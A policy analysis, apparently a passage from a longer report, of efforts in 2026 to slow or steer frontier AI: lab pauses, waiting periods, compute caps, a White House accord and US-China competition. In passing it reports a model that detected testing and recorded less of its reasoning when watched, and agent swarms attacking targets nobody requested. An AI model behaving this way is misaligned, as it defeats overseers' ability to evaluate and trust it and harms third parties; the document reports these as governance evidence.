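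The largest obstacle to stopping AI may be what a state or company could gain by continuing while others stop. Maas observes that states and companies have most often given up a technology unilaterally when it had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge and an uneasy public. Only the last condition is clearly present for AI. Companies sell each new model, several of them compete, and states fear falling behind in the way Dafoe described. Unlike mirror bacteria, AI also has many users, who would notice what they lost if it were stopped.

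Barnett also thinks some of these obstacles would be easier to reverse than others. He considers corporate lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspectors reversible. He expects scattered chips and society's dependence on AI to be difficult to reverse, and better training methods and dangerous models to be almost impossible to take back. A frightening accident might therefore persuade governments to act after they had lost the means to do so. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do.

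## Attempts to slow or steer advanced AI

Barnett feared that governments would act only after losing the means to do so, but some people have tried to act sooner. Their attempts test voluntarist control directly, because each involved someone who wanted AI to develop differently and had some way to push for that. The attempts differ most in whether anyone could enforce them.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories had no power over the laboratories, and no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

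In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and set up inspections, which did not depend on how capable the models were.

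### Promises that companies write for themselves

Several AI companies have adopted "if-then commitments", under which they will add specified safeguards to a model or hold it back if it turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these policies to a minimum viable product, an early version that a firm releases to find its faults. Companies would publish vague commitments, try them out and keep revising them, because mature research on AI risks could take decades. He suggests that critics pay less attention to a policy's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions the policy left open.

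Letting AI companies revise their own safety policies resembles Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct, but it also lets them weaken those policies. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause makes sense for a company in a race, but it lets the least careful competitor set the standard for the others.

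AI companies sometimes slow their own development. In 2026 OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers then found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, they told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause gave the testers time, but nobody was obliged to act on their findings.

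Anthropic's commitments have become less dependent on its rivals. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, the company's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The blog had criticised that pledge in June 2026. In September Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and in November it announced a delay that did not depend on them. But Anthropic still decides when it has met its own conditions.

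Anthropic's safety policy also contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Letting a company meet a threshold by forecasting allows it to act early, as Collingridge's dilemma calls for, but outsiders can do little to check the company's expectations.

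### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because it has great benefits. He thinks companies should slow down enough to steer the technology.

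*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, though no incident had prompted the delay. It quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

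Anthropic is using the delay to work on safety and security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the delay.

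The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress and assumes that other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

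Six weeks and three days can both be right, because the first measures the delay to one training run and the second measures the delay to the whole research programme. If a training run starts six weeks late, customers may get the resulting model six weeks late. But researchers keep learning in the meantime, so the model they train in January can be better than the one they would have trained in November. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6 percent faster, the company loses 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The group's own model of the delay is more complicated than this sum.

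Outsiders cannot confirm even the six weeks. Readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent this period on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when the run begins. The blog still accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its October securities filing, where false statements carry legal risk.

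Investors do not seem to have lost confidence in Anthropic over the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because funds that track certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic appears to have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months.

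### Measures that would slow research itself

The six-week delay had little effect because it did not apply to the research that makes the next model better. One measure that does is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

Another approach is to limit the computing power used to improve AI capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then reduce the share they use to improve capabilities. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities and would move most of that to serving customers and to safety.

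| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Announced by Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Proposed for law | About 2 months, and 3.5–5 months |
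| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | Proposed | About a year until AI research begins to accelerate explosively |

A two-week wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to every new model. It should also slow research more as time passes, since each newer model does a larger share of the work. The group says the uncertainty is high, and its estimate for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that companies would apply it to every small improvement. All four figures come from people who want a slowdown, although their estimate for Anthropic's delay shows that they do not exaggerate the value of every measure they welcome.

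elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a cap on computing power but would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research at once, while a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits. The authors also say that the choice is close enough for political feasibility to decide it.

Every such rule needs a measure that companies cannot easily cheat. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not train models that predict text better than an agreed level until people could monitor AI to an agreed standard.

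Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limiting how well models predict text in pretraining would help, but less than other measures. A company could evade the limit by, for example, training a very capable model that never used the letter Z, because the model would predict ordinary text badly enough to comply. Pachocki himself acknowledged that the limit would miss improvements made after pretraining. Any simple measure of a complicated system has gaps like these, and the companies restrained by the rule would have a reason to look for them.

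Waiting periods have a similar gap. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts alignment and security work, and the company itself decides which projects qualify. A better method for training a model to follow instructions, for example, might make the model both safer and more useful for research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure the problems are fixed.

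This arrangement follows sound engineering practice, since each layer can catch failures in the one before. But the agreement sets no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* confirms that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

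Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD came to the meeting but did not sign the accord. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not explain how it would work.

Independent checking still depends on each company's permission. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access by changing its policy, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for promising this access but thinks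 they have not fully delivered it, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

The accord gives little evidence that companies and a government can jointly control the pace of AI. The parties agreed on how companies should check their own work, and the text left open whether those steps might become law.

### Laws and local votes

A law could bind companies that never volunteered. Amodei wants one with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and limits that hold back more capable models until safety and security improve to match. It would let the government block a model's training, internal use, or release. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

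Lifland supports giving the government power to block a model but expects disputes over its use, because nobody yet has a reliable way to assess the risk. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy the paperwork without changing what they do. He cites Anthropic's response to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Although Anthropic supports regulation, it wrote one framework for the law and kept a separate safety policy for its own decisions.

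A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would avoid the arguments over thresholds and waiting periods only if lawmakers could specify in advance which systems it covered, but developers cannot reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

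The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have proposals to consider, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has since accepted voluntary checks, so he seems more likely to sign a law that makes those checks compulsory than one that limits the speed of AI development.

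Local voters can try to slow AI more simply, by opposing the data centres it runs on. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres and opposed the centres in nearly all of them. Such votes can be legally binding, unlike the White House accord, but only within a small area. A company turned away by one town can build in another, so the votes may change where data centres are built without much changing how many. Voters may also have been thinking about their electricity bills, in which case the results are weak evidence of how fast they want AI to advance.

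### How far one company or country can go alone

Amodei hopes other companies will copy good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Something like this happened in September, when OpenAI, soon after Anthropic, promised to admit independent evaluators.

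Leading by example seems to work best when other companies can follow without giving up much. A company that lets evaluators in loses some privacy, but one that slows down can lose its position. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom, and that a company trying to lead by example speeds up the field by staying ahead. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that all wanted to slow down might still need a government to make such an agreement lawful.

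A government that acted would face the same problem with other countries. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lead is six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and benefit from stolen or leaked research.

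ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader, and who loses some of that help if the leader slows down. The article concludes that limits on American computing power or on automated research would use up part of the US lead, but probably not all of it. Longer safety tests before release might even preserve the lead, since Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for starting with domestic rules.

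Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that American officials would ever consider their lead large enough to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. They wanted stricter export controls so that the United States could slow down later, but any increase in the lead could also become something new to protect. She thinks much of the fear of losing that lead rests on misleading evidence, such as Chinese ambitions treated as achievements. If she is right, the obstacle is partly a lack of will, even where a government has the means to act.

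Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, and would therefore require an agreement with China. Both views are compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate. The United States could probably gain some months without China, but not a decade.

The prospects for such an agreement are mixed. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan is open to that reading because it combines safety cooperation with continued export controls, much as Baruch's plan would have preserved the American lead in atomic weapons. But Amodei notes in his November essay that the two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting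 AI incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it would give each side some practice in reporting its failures to the other.

### Whether to restrict AI or adapt to it

Even if governments could act together, they would also have to agree on what to do. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies will have time to adapt. New methods may appear quickly in a laboratory, but people must then turn them into products, and organisations must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

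They therefore favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for sales or fraud, so training the model to refuse is poor protection. Email filters and web browsers can stop the fraud more effectively, whichever model wrote the message. Restricting access to powerful models fails completely once someone leaks or copies one, and until then it concentrates power in the few companies allowed to have them.

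Proponents of international limits reply that some harms would come too fast for anyone to adapt. Amodei cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Filters and repairs help only if defenders have time to install them, and a regulator may correct a fast-growing error too late to contain it. Concentrated power may then seem acceptable if it helps prevent such harms.

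*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed published version of this position. According to Semafor's *View*, the plan would have the United States and China halt frontier research for a couple of years while people built safeguards, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor notes that existing AI could still produce years of economic growth during the halt, but compares the plan to a fairy tale because it relies on leaders to set aside politics and greed.

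The two sides disagree partly about power but mostly about speed, on which there is now some evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on tidy test problems with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work is messier, and models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts had implied. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the companies that build AI should be among the quickest to adopt it.

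Others drew the opposite conclusion from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, but warns against treating that as the expected outcome. He rejects any plan that depends on it arriving, or not arriving, that year.

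Both findings can be true, because AI may speed up the well-specified parts of research while people still do the messy parts. How much research speeds up overall depends on whether the messy parts continue to limit its pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to change their minds if AI did whole research projects without people and the results showed up outside test scores, for example in new products that organisations adopted within months. An attack that spread through well-defended systems faster than anyone could repair them would also count against resilience. The incidents of 2026 are weaker evidence, because simple precautions would have prevented some of them.

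Supporters of restriction would have reason to reconsider if AI did a growing share of the research for several years and progress did not accelerate further. They should also become less worried if ordinary defences kept containing more capable models, or if researchers developed an alignment test that a model could not pass by recognising it as a test. Even supporters still convinced of the danger would have reason to change course if there were better evidence that copied models make any restriction ineffective.

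Jonas's rule would favour restriction here because, if adaptation is too slow, the event that reveals this might leave nobody able to respond. But the rule helps only if restriction would work. A failed restriction could leave societies without control over AI or practice in living with it.

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could settle the dispute. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment. Audited figures on how companies use their computing power and how much research their models do would let both sides check their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want better information about how people use AI, so a disclosure rule could win support from people who would oppose the cap Larsen and Dean want to build on it.
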